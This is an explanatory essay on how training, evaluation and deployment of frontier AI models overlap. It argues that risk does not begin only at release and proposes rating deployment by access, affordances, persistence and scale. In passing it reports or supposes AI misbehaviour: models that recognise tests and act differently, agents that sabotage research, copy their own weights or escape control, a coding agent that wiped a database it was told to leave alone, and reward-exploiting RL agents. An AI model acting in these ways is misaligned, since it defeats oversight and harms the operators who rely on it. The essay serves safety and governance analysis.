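# The Blurring Boundary Between Training, Evaluation and Deployment of Frontier AI

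## How a frontier model is built, tested and released

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A company trains a model, evaluates what it can do and how it behaves, and then deploys it for real work. Safety rules, both in law and in companies' own policies, depend on these stages. For example, a rule may require a test before release. It therefore matters where one stage ends and the next begins, but this has become harder to determine as models have started acting on real computer systems earlier in their development.

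The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts and published in February 2026, describes the usual sequence as six stages that often overlap in practice: collecting data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a system, deployment and release, and monitoring and updates. Testing is not a separate stage on this list because developers test at several points.

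An invented example shows the sequence without the overlaps. Suppose a company wants a model that writes and repairs software, and names it Lathe.

### Pretraining

Lathe begins as a neural network, a very large set of connected units. Each connection has a strength, given by a number called a weight, and the weights start out random. The company collects a huge body of text and code and removes duplicates, harmful material and perhaps passages that contain dangerous knowledge. Training software feeds the network a stretch of this text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. No single weight contains what the model has learned, and the same network with different weights would behave differently.

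All this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The company saves the weights at intervals so that a crash doesn't force it to start again. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Engineers can return to it after a failure, or load it on another machine to see how the model is progressing.

What comes out is a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not yet behave like an assistant. Few people can reach Lathe at this point: the engineers who run the job and the researchers who inspect its checkpoints. Lathe can reach nothing. Text goes in, predictions come out, and no program acts on the predictions. (The checkpoints need guarding all the same, since anyone who copied the file would have the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that company's flagship model, lists encryption and tighter access controls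 for checkpoints among its safeguards.)

### Post-training

Post-training turns the base model into something a customer could use. It often starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of good examples. For Lathe, these would be clean bug fixes and useful answers to programmers' questions. Reinforcement learning (RL) follows. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Automatic checks can often score attempts at mathematics and programming tasks.

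Lathe might be given a small accounting program that produces wrong totals, along with a set of tests that a repaired version must pass. One complete attempt, from opening the files to handing in a fix, is a rollout, whether or not the fix works. If the company collects 64 rollouts on this bug and 10 pass, the training software adjusts Lathe's weights to make the steps in those 10 more probable and the steps in the other 54 less probable. The slightly changed Lathe then attempts the next task, and the cycle of attempts and adjustments continues throughout training. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models go on learning, calls this on-policy learning, because the model under training produces its own training data.

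Every rollout takes place in an environment, meaning the files, programs and websites that the model can use during the attempt. The environment limits what the model can do. Lathe's environment includes a copy of the accounting program, a way to run code and perhaps some saved pages of documentation.

Lathe is a language model, so it can only produce text. To open a file, it writes a request in an agreed format. Software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding or a harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. This is called tool use. A model that carries out a task this way over many steps, with each result feeding into the next request, is called an agent.

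An unfinished model may well write code that deletes the wrong files, so the company runs Lathe in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, describes sandboxes as "isolated testing spaces with strict limitations on external access and impacts".

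More people have access to Lathe at this stage, including paid raters as well as the researchers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that it engages workers through data platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and test the model with deliberate attacks. Lathe can access whatever is in the sandbox. In the standard setup, the sandbox contains copies and simulations, though a developer may also connect RL to live tools.

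### Freezing, testing and release

At some point the company stops training and picks one checkpoint to release. Its weights are then frozen, meaning nobody changes them from then on. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, explains that praising a good answer during a chat therefore has no effect on the weights, which users easily miss.

Testers then run many evaluations on the frozen Lathe. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in some field. These evaluations test whether Lathe fixes real bugs, could break into a computer and refuses to write malware. Quick checks on checkpoints have already run during training, although the Frontier Model Forum notes that a standard test may reveal little about an early model before fine-tuning. Mostly automated assessments take days. More thorough ones, for a model close to a worrying level of ability,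 take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings call for it. The people with access to Lathe now include an assessment team, which most developers keep separate from the team that built the model, and red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful behaviour. Lathe has access to practice machines and any tools the testers give it. If the company requires a review of the results before the model moves on, that review is a gate.

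Customers get the model only as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The company puts Lathe into a code editor, adds a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any customer's message.

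Deployment means putting the system to its intended use, either internally, with the developer's own staff as users, or externally. Release means making the model available to people outside the developer, whether a few testers or everyone. The safety report uses "model release" more narrowly, for access to the model itself rather than to the finished product. In the simplest case, the company first opens Lathe to a few trusted partners, with a cap on each partner's use, and some weeks later to the public.

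Once Lathe is released, anyone with an account can use it, and it can act on whatever its customers connect to it, including their code, their cloud servers or a shop's live payment system. If the developer also publishes the weights for download, as makers of open-weight models do, users can strip out safeguards and run the model where nobody monitors it, and the developer cannot recall it.

### Why the freeze matters to a test

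Test results from before release describe the released model only if it is the same model that was tested and it behaves the same way in testing and in use. Freezing the model does much to ensure the first condition but nothing to ensure the second.

Machine learning students learn a related rule early, which is to keep training and testing separate. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, says they learn to regard mixing the two as "almost a sin". If a model went on learning after deployment, she says, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore".

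A snapshot of a model has frozen weights, but a programmer who requests a model by name may not always get the same snapshot. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID stands for one fixed snapshot, and a new version gets a new ID. Some names are instead aliases for other models or snapshots. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists "gpt-5.6" as an alias that sends requests to gpt-5.6-sol, and Anthropic's aliases for some older models lead to the most recent snapshot, so a programmer who uses one may get different weights in June than in March.

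Developers may also deliberately test a different version of a model from the one they release. For its chemical and biological tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic used several snapshots, including an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards against harmful requests. This is sensible because refusals would hide what the model knows. Expert red-teaming and the trials measuring how much the model helps people with dangerous work ran on that earlier version. Anthropic says it expects the risk-relevant abilities of this version and the final model to be broadly similar. That is probably right, but Anthropic did not compare the two directly.

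A released product can also include safeguards outside the model. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 adds classifiers, automatic filters for sensitive topics such as biology and cybersecurity. When a classifier triggers in the Claude app, the request goes to an older Claude model, so the user gets an answer from different weights. Tests of Fable 5 therefore measure the system the public uses rather than the underlying model alone, which is what tests of Mythos 5 measure. OpenAI likewise runs its benchmark of difficult safety conversations on Astra without the system-level safeguards, to check the model's underlying behaviour. Readers of either company's scores need to know whether a test covered the model alone or the model with its safeguards.

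The assumption that a model behaves alike in testing and deployment can fail when its tools change. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model with internet access and other tools will perform differently on the same assessment from a model without them, and that a model which fails with today's tools may pass with next year's. Suppose Lathe's testers gave it a practice network of three machines, and a customer then gives it administrator passwords to three hundred. The weights are identical, but no test covered the situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. It also reports that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which is another reason they may behave differently in the two settings.

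### Three things called an update

An "update" to an AI product can mean any of three different changes, and each has a different effect on how well earlier test results still apply.

One is new weights. The company trains Lathe further and ships Lathe 2. Behaviour can change anywhere, including in skills that nobody meant to touch, because new training can overwrite what the network learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark, TRACE, on which training a model on a series of new tasks eroded both its safety training and its general ability. A developer can also make a smaller update by freezing the original weights and training a thin extra layer on top, which Transformer compares to a sticky note in a cookbook. This can still change the model's behaviour, so old results need checking here as well.

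Another is a change to the instructions or tools around the same weights. The company rewrites Lathe's system prompt, or adds a tool that lets it publish code straight to a live website. This changes the model's affordances, the actions that its tools, permissions and connections make possible. A version of Lathe that could only suggest a faulty fix can now release one to the public. Changes of this kind can be much less visible than a new tool. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the step that picks each word from the model's probabilities) may change while a model ID stays the same, and that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour.

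The remaining one is stored memory that the model looks up. Lathe's software might save a note that a certain customer's full test suite takes an hour and that the customer was happy with a shorter one. Next time, the software finds the note and adds it to the model's input. Transformer compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Developers change instructions and tools on purpose, but memory builds up through ordinary use. After a few months, each customer in a sense has a different version of Lathe, though the weights are the same.

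*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark paper, describes an agent after *n* learning updates by its weights θₙ and its harness state sₙ, which covers memories, skills and anything else the software retains between tasks. Learning may change θ, s or both. A freeze keeps θ fixed, but s can still change.

Changes to s can affect what an agent does even if θ never changes. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), a study of agents that adapt after deployment, found that retained experience reduced repeated exploration but could also lead agents to skip checks that the task required. Lathe's note about the shorter test suite could likewise lead the agent to skip the full suite when it would have caught a bug.

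The three kinds of change can also feed into one another. Some products use user traffic to update the weights, θ. Hou and colleagues describe a system called SKILL0 that first gathers reusable skills in a library outside the model, as part of s, and then trains selected ones into θ.

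## The assumption that risk begins at release

Lathe's path from sandbox to customers suggests an obvious place for a safety check, since at release its maker loses much of its control over who uses the model and what the model can reach. Many people who write about AI risk, and many who write the rules for it, therefore treat release as the moment when serious risk begins and concentrate the safeguards there. This is the release-centred risk model. Its supporters rarely set it out in full, but as an argument it runs roughly like this:

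1. A model can do harm only through contact with the world, meaning people, computer systems or equipment outside its own sandbox.
2. That contact begins at release.
3. The model that the company releases is the one that it tested.
4. The size of the harm depends on how widely people use the model.
5. Therefore a gate at release catches most of the risk.

The conclusion is about the share of total expected harm that the gate prevents. Let B be the expected harm before the gate, and A the expected harm after it if there were no gate. If the gate prevents a fraction d of A, it removes dA / (A + B) of the total. Premises 1 and 2 together imply that B is close to zero. Premise 4 implies that A is large, because use grows so much after release. Premise 3 supports a high d, because reviewers learn little from testing a model that differs from the one on sale.

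If, to use invented figures, expected harm is 9 units after release (A) and 1 unit before it (B), a release gate that prevents 80 per cent of the harm after release (d = 0.8) removes 72 per cent of all expected harm. If B rises to equal A, the same gate removes only 40 per cent. The premises also omit that d depends on whether the tests detect danger and whether the company acts on a bad result.

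### The precedent of product safety

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares AI with products that are tested before general sale, such as cars (crash tests), toys (checks for parts that could choke a child) and medical devices (clinical trials). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, accepts that this approach suits products whose main risk falls on the consumer. It says the approach would also suit AI if most of the risk came from malicious users or mass adoption.

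All four premises hold reasonably well for a toy. A loose part will not choke a child while the toy is in the factory, the toys in shops come off the same production line as the toys tested in the laboratory, and each sale exposes another child. Product-safety law therefore tends to impose its duties when a maker puts a product on the market.

The medical case fits less neatly, because a clinical trial puts an unapproved device into a patient's body. Regulators have separate rules for the trial itself. Even in product safety, then, a check before sale is sometimes not enough.

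Product-safety practice also relies on knowing what the product is for. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that risk managers following established standards start by stating the intended use, likely users and operating conditions. Crash testers know roughly which collisions to simulate, but a reviewer of Lathe has no comparable list because customers decide what to connect it to. Ziosi and colleagues add that most AI-specific standards date from before general-purpose models and address narrow systems, and that most organisations don't systematically list how people might misuse their general-purpose models. Not knowing how a model will be used lowers d, the share of later harm that the gate prevents, so it would be a problem even if nothing went wrong before release.

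### Company safety frameworks

AI companies began publishing their own rules for severe risks in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had such policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of these companies define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. They test their models against the thresholds and add safeguards if a model reaches one. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, and nine describe conditions under which they would halt a deployment.

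OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards to release at one level of capability but not at the next. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI does not deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. This makes sense if the danger is a novice with a weapons project, who normally gets access to the model only after release. A model reaches "Critical" when it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well, whether or not it plans to deploy the model.

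So the companies relied only partly on premise 2, that contact begins at release. OpenAI requires security controls during development even for High models. Of the twelve companies in METR's count, eleven address protecting weights from theft and eight give conditions for halting development. METR found that the policies that specify when to test typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after it.

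A two-level rule like OpenAI's is a reasonable compromise, but the extra safeguards apply only once the company knows that a model has reached Critical. A model in training may reach that level between checks.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the fullest defence of the idea that risk comes with use. In this essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades through the decisions of people and institutions.

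"AI as Normal Technology" divides the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which sometimes happens only after firms, social norms and laws have changed. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to show large gains from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work.

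Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benefits and risks arise "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". They restated this without the word "primarily" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), writing that benefits and risks are realised when AI is deployed, not when it is developed. On this view, companies, governments and users have many chances to intervene between a new capability and its effects.

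Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" also relies on gradual access to answer fears about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might break traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. They argue that organisations give a system consequential work only after it has performed reliably on less critical work. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning is notorious for producing agents that exploit a badly specified goal, such as a boat-racing program that circled endlessly to collect points, but they expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended real settings. The weak point in this argument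 is its assumption that a system's early trials take place somewhere harmless.

Narayanan and Kapoor broadly accept that harm comes through use, but they disagree that a check at release would catch most of it. They cite a tool that the health-software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool had been relying on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

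Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can establish AI risks well before deployment, and they argue that the main defences belong downstream of the model. They point out that a model asked for a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so email filters and browser protections do more against fraud than refusals by the model. They call this approach resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it.

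In their thesis, deployment is also broader than release. If a company's own engineers use Lathe on the company's servers and it deletes a database, the harm has come from deployment, even though no outsider has ever used the model. Such a case would count against a gate at release but not against the claim that risks come from deployment. Harm during a training run would be harder to reconcile with their thesis, though the word "primarily" in the original essay allows exceptions.

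Kapoor and Narayanan also limit premise 4, that harm depends on how widely people use a model. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they explain that slow diffusion is their argument about jobs and the economy. Their argument about misuse concerns whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, since an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything, and one capable user may be enough.

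They still prefer resilience to heavy restrictions on release, partly because they estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. On that estimate, restricting release would keep a dangerous capability from the public for only a few months. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) keeps the claim that human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation, while calling for a broad portfolio of defences. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) responds at length to the incidents in which agents escaped their developers' control.

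### The strongest version

The release-centred model's conclusion can hold even if premise 2 is not exactly true. Some contact can occur before release, as long as the harm before release (B) stays small compared with the harm after it (A).

There are good reasons to expect risk to begin at release. Before then, the developer knows who is using the model and can stop it at any time, whereas a released model may have millions of users, including people who intend harm. A mistake in the company's own sandbox usually means losing a machine or a day's work, but the same mistake in a released product can recur for every customer.

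One company decides on a release, and it happens publicly on a specific date, so an outside body can check whether the company tested the model first. Supervising every training run and internal experiment would mean watching a company's daily research, most of which is harmless. Even METR, the main critic of relying on pre-deployment testing, thinks it can prevent many harms, including cybercrime through a public model and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons. METR calls such testing probably necessary but insufficient by itself.

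To overturn the conclusion, a critic needs evidence that harm before release is large enough to matter compared with harm after it, or that pre-release tests reveal too little about what happens afterward. A single accident before release is not enough.

### Early objections

By 2022, some AI safety researchers were questioning the two-stage picture. They observed that people use "training" and "deployment" as shorthand for several properties that need not go together. As the terms are commonly used, training means that the weights change, mistakes do little harm, and the model is isolated and meets a fairly fixed range of situations. In deployment, the weights often stay fixed, mistakes can do serious harm, the model acts on the world, and conditions shift unpredictably. But a robot can break expensive equipment while it learns, and a company can keep adjusting the weights of a product already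 in use. OpenAI had already trained WebGPT, which used a web browser to answer questions, without fully isolating it.

These researchers expected such mixtures to become common. Some skills are hard or impossible to learn without interacting with the real world, so developers would allow more of that interaction during training. Models would also become useful partway through long training runs, and companies would start using them internally before training ended.

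Another part of the argument concerned distributional shift, the difference between the situations in which a model learned and those it meets later. The usual worry is that a model behaves well in training and then badly when it meets something unfamiliar in deployment. The alternative worry was that a model, as it becomes more capable, can form plans it could not have formed earlier, even if its surroundings stay the same. Most of this growth in capability happens during training, before any gate at release. Under this view, safety depends on how fast the model's abilities change compared with how often people check it.

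This prediction was not based on an experiment, and its proponents said the two-stage picture was usually still a good approximation. Other researchers wanted to keep the stages separate. They proposed a distinct testing phase with fixed weights, strict isolation and test situations deliberately unlike those in training, and they thought governance would have to enforce it. Proponents of the original argument liked the idea but doubted that anyone could securely isolate a sufficiently powerful system, or easily persuade developers to give up something as useful as training on live systems.

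METR's January 2025 essay was more specific about how harm could occur before release. Someone could steal the weights, and testing the released product does little about the harm that could follow. Employees could misuse the model, which they may have access to before outsiders know it exists. During training or internal use, a misaligned agent could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside machines or persuade people to help it. METR compared these risks with those of work on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society requires strong security long before anyone uses the results.

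The essay also distinguishes between these risks by how easily a developer can end them. Withdrawing a model from public access ends the risk from outside users, and stopping internal use ends the risk from employees. But after training stops, the weights remain on the company's servers, where a thief can copy them until the company secures or deletes them.

METR recommended testing for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use, forecasting abilities before training, monitoring internal use and telling the public more about unreleased models. It based its case on ways harm could happen rather than on incidents, and did not estimate how likely each was. In early 2025, a defender of the release-centred approach could accept that all of these were possible and still consider the total risk small.

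### Which premise each overlap threatens

Since then, the stages have overlapped in several different ways, and each puts pressure on a different part of the argument.

| Overlap | Premise under pressure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training with live access | Contact begins at release (2) | The model can act on real systems while its weights are still changing. |
| Tests that reach real systems | Contact begins at release (2) | The check before the gate can itself cause harm. |
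| Models that recognise tests | The released model is the one tested (3) | The weights may be identical while behaviour differs between testing and use. |
| Internal deployment | Contact begins at release (2), and harm depends on how widely people use the model (4) | There are few users, but the model may have broad permissions on important systems. |
| Theft of weights | Contact begins at release (2), and harm depends on how widely people use the model (4) | One thief can run the model without any release. |
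| Learning after release | The released model is the one tested (3) | The weights or stored memory continue to change after the test. |

These overlaps are all consistent with premise 1, that harm requires contact with the world, because in each case a model causes harm only once it can affect something or someone outside its sandbox.

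## Deployment as a matter of degree

How much contact a model has with the world depends on more than whether its developer has released it. Suppose Lathe's maker puts the model on a public website, where it has no tools and can only answer questions about code. Meanwhile, one of the company's engineers leaves another copy running overnight with administrator passwords to the company's servers. Only the website is a release, but the overnight run could do more damage.

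Asking whether Lathe is deployed gives no way to compare the two cases. Four separate measurements do: access, affordances, persistence and scale.

### The four dimensions

Access means who can give the model instructions or hold a copy of its weights. It varies in breadth, which is how many people have access and how the developer picks them, and in depth, which is how much they can change. Customers usually go through an interface that meters and logs what they do. Staff may be able to rewrite the system prompt or connect new tools, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. A small group with that depth of access can do things that a much larger group of customers cannot.

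Affordances are what the model can act on. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes them from permissions. For example, an AI system might be able to open a social media site but lack permission to publish there. The definition in the first section covers both. Instructions don't reduce affordances, because a model can fail to follow them. The playbook mentions a coding agent that wiped a live database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. Lathe would have fewer affordances if it lost the database password, but not if it were only told to leave the database alone. Its affordances depend on what the setup allows, which may be more than its engineers intended.

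Persistence is how long the model works without a person stepping in, and what it carries over to later tasks. The two can vary independently. For example, a chat assistant may answer in seconds but remember a customer for a year, while an agent may work for three days and keep nothing. The model may carry over notes and files, the harness state *s* from the first section, or, in training, a change to the weights θ. Apollo's researchers instead use "persistence" to mean the difficulty of interrupting a harm once it has begun.

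Scale is how many copies of the model run, or how many tasks they attempt. It differs from access because one person can start 10,000 copies, and a training program can start millions of rollouts with no user. The total number of tasks determines how many chances there are for a rare mistake to occur. The number of copies running at once affects whether anyone can react to a mistake in time.

Any of the four can be high while the others stay low:

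- **Access:** everyone can use a text-only Lathe with no memory, but only a few dozen people bother.
- **Affordances:** one engineer gives Lathe the password to a live payment system for a single two-minute repair.
- **Persistence:** a researcher leaves one copy in a sealed sandbox for three weeks to work on a proof, with a file of notes to return to.
- **Scale:** an RL run consists of millions of short rollouts, all in sealed sandboxes.

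Access, affordances, persistence and scale raise risk in different ways. Wider access makes it more likely that someone with bad intentions will use the model. Greater affordances let a single action do more damage. Persistence lets an early mistake affect later steps before anyone notices. At larger scale, events that are unlikely in any single use can be expected to happen.

The four dimensions describe how people use a model, so they leave out its capability, but capability still affects how much they matter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) makes this point about work before release, saying that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

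### Where the idea of degrees came from

Researchers first graded release. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months, and continued its research alone and with outside partners in the meantime. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, placed such choices on a ladder in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Its six levels are:

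1. fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use any part of the system;
2. gradual or staged release;
3. hosted access, through the developer's own website or app;
4. access for other people's programs, through an application programming interface (API);
5. downloadable weights;
6. fully open, with training data and code as well.

Moving up the ladder makes a system easier for outsiders to audit and harder for its developer to control. The levels describe planned releases, which don't always go as intended. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman also warns that a developer who restricts downloads to approved people can't fully monitor whether they share the files.

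The ladder measures access and little else. Its bottom level covers everything that stays inside the developer, so an idle checkpoint, a training run on the live web and an agent with control of the company's servers all count as fully closed. That was a reasonable simplification for 2018 to 2022, the years Solaiman studied, when most of these systems produced text or images for a person to read. (Staged release is also an odd rung, since it is a schedule for moving between levels rather than an amount of access.)

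Solaiman later examined, with Bommasani and other colleagues, whether people can use what a developer has released. *Beyond Release* (2025) divides access into resourcing (the money and hardware needed), technical usability (such as a simple interface) and utility (such as whether the model handles the user's language). Anyone could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, but running it took at least eight specialised chips, at an upfront cost of at least $200,000. Someone without the money could more easily use a closed model through a website. These factors also affect misuse, since a good interface makes a model easier to use for people with bad intentions too.

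Solaiman and colleagues also discuss scale, but they mean how many people a system reaches and how well its provider can monitor them, intervene and withdraw access. By this measure, a training run with two million rollouts has zero scale because it reaches nobody. Their three axes also leave out affordances and persistence.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is about structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In a footnote, Buhl, Sett and colleagues define deployment more broadly, as "releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks", and add that it has many types and degrees. The part about real-world tasks covers internal use, as does the definition in the first section.

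Their examples of degree, though, are open weights and API access, which again differ in who can use the model. They define the setting that a safety case must cover mainly by who can access the model and in what ways. "In what ways" could include affordances, but the definition has no measure of how long the model runs or how many tasks it does. A rollout that visits live websites is also hard to classify, since nobody has released the model and the task may be an exercise.

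Kwon and Casper come closer by comparing internal and external deployment under three headings: how the company configures the system, how people access it and what they use it for. They include affordances that outsiders never get, such as launching training runs. They have no heading for run length or the number of tasks, and these omissions matter more for agents than they did for GPT-2, which could not act on anything.

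### Seven cases compared

The ratings below use rough, illustrative cut-offs. Access is low if only the developer's own staff can use the model, medium if outsiders selected by the developer can, and high if anyone can sign up or download it. Affordances are low if the model can't act outside a sandbox, medium if it has limited use of live systems, and high if it can change systems that people depend on. Persistence is low if a run lasts up to an hour and saves no notes, medium if it lasts several hours or saves notes, and high if it lasts a day or more and saves notes. Scale is low below 10,000 tasks a month, medium up to a million, and high above that.

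| Case | Access | Affordances | Persistence | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline training rollouts | Low: training staff | Low: sealed sandbox | Low: short runs, though the weights change | High: millions of rollouts |
| Training rollouts with live web access | Low: training staff | Medium: real websites | Low: short runs, though the weights change | High: millions of rollouts |
| Outside evaluator's test with safeguards off | Medium: one selected team | Low: practice machines, if the sandbox holds | Medium: hours per attempt | Low: hundreds or thousands of attempts |
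| Internal coding agent | Low: staff only, but with deep access | High: company code and servers | High: long runs with saved notes | Medium: many tasks per employee |
| Trusted testers | Medium: selected outsiders | Medium: some real code and accounts | Medium: saved notes | Medium: capped use |
| Public interface | High: anyone with an account | Medium to high: whatever customers connect | Medium: short tasks, often with memory | High: millions of tasks |
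| Downloadable weights | High: anyone with the hardware | Unknown: each user decides | Unknown: each user decides | Unknown: nobody can count |

These values are typical, but a particular product could differ. For example, a chat website with no tools would have low affordances, and an evaluator might receive internet access.

Public interfaces and downloadable weights rank highest on access, as the release-centred model would suggest. The internal coding agent equals or exceeds the public interface on affordances, and an offline training run ranks alongside a public product on scale. The first two rows differ only in affordances, so a developer can move from one to the other by changing a network setting, without a new model or an announcement.

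The evaluator's test is unusual because the model's affordances are low only if the sandbox works. Because the safeguards are off, a leak would expose outside systems to a version of the model that the developer would not release.

The unknowns in the last row are a reason for caution about open weights, separate from any estimate of harm.

### How many outside actions to expect

Scale and affordances together determine how often a model does something unauthorised outside its sandbox. If a model performs N tasks and each has a probability p of including one such action, the expected number of these actions is N × p.

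As an invented example, take a training run with 2 million rollouts and live web access, in which one rollout per 100,000 takes an unauthorised action on an outside system:

2,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 20 expected actions

In an equally invented small release, 500 trusted testers each give the model 40 tasks, for a total of 20,000. At the same rate, the expected number of actions is 0.2. If the tasks are independent, at least one action is almost certain during training, but the chance of one during the release is about 18 per cent. Even if the testers' broader tools make the rate ten times higher, the release produces 2 expected actions, a tenth of the training figure. A training run can therefore involve more unauthorised contact with the outside world than the small release that follows it.

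The comparison does not hold for a large release. A public product that handles 100 million tasks a month would produce 1,000 such actions a month at the original rate.

More contact also doesn't always mean more harm. Suppose the 20 training actions are mostly forbidden downloads that each do 1 unit of harm, while an unauthorised action on a tester's payment system does 1,000. Expected harm is then 20 units in training and 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 in the small release. The training run adds to B, the previous section's term for harm before the gate, but we can't tell by how much from the number of actions alone.

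The rate p may also change during training. If an unauthorised action raises the score, RL can make it more common. If p stays at 1 in 100,000 for the first million rollouts and rises to 10 in 100,000 for the second million, the expected total is 10 + 100 = 110. The rollouts are also probably not independent. One hole in a sandbox may let out thousands of rollouts on the same day, so an average of 20 could mean that 99 training runs in 100 have no incidents and the remaining one has 2,000.

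Small tests give little information about rates this low. If p is 1 in 100,000, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. As a rule of thumb, after n independent trials with no incident, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. A clean test of 10,000 tasks therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, which could still mean up to 600 actions across 2 million rollouts. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials under the same conditions.

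Scale also matters for any safety target that covers a period of time. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues treat the risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more. A developer can't check a yearly limit without knowing how many tasks its models will attempt that year, and a model that meets the limit at one scale may exceed it at ten times that scale.

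### Hard cases

A model that only grades another model's attempts during training is hard to classify. Suppose the company uses the finished Lathe to score the rollouts of its successor, Lathe 2. Lathe reads each attempt and returns a number. It has no customers or tools and keeps no notes. Each grading takes seconds, but the training run needs millions of them.

On Solaiman's ladder, this use of Lathe is fully closed. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, would probably count it as internal deployment, which they define as the use of a model for privileged tasks. These are tasks that materially shape a developer's research or infrastructure, such as model evaluation and generating training data. The paper's definition is partly meant to include models that are also sold to the public when they do such work.

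Of the four dimensions, access, persistence and probably scale are easy to rate, but affordances are harder. The old Lathe outputs only a score, but the training software uses that score to change Lathe 2's weights. If nobody checks the scores, a consistent bias in the grader becomes a bias in the next model. A useful test is whether a change in the model's output would change something outside its sandbox with no person in between. Here it would, so the grader has considerable affordances even though it can't open a web page. The ratings still leave out part of the risk, because the run is brief but its effect on Lathe 2 may last for years.

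Shadow deployment is nearly the reverse. According to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a software-engineering paper, companies often run a new model on live customer requests and log its answers without showing them to anyone. The next step may be a canary release, which sends a small fraction of real traffic to the new model while engineers compare quality and cost. The shadow model processes real requests at high scale but affects nobody, so its access and affordances are low, provided that the software also blocks its tool calls. A shadow copy of Lathe that could really delete files would be an ordinary but unmonitored deployment.

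Affordances can also pass from one model to another. Kwon and Casper describe internal setups in which one AI system decides which others to call. If Lathe has no server password but can instruct an agent that has one, Lathe can in practice act on the server. Its rating should include whatever the agents it directs can do, which may be hard to list in advance.

A checkpoint in storage rates low on access and zero on the other three dimensions. The four dimensions measure what a model is doing and for whom, so they do not capture the risk of theft.

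### Can regulators use a scale?

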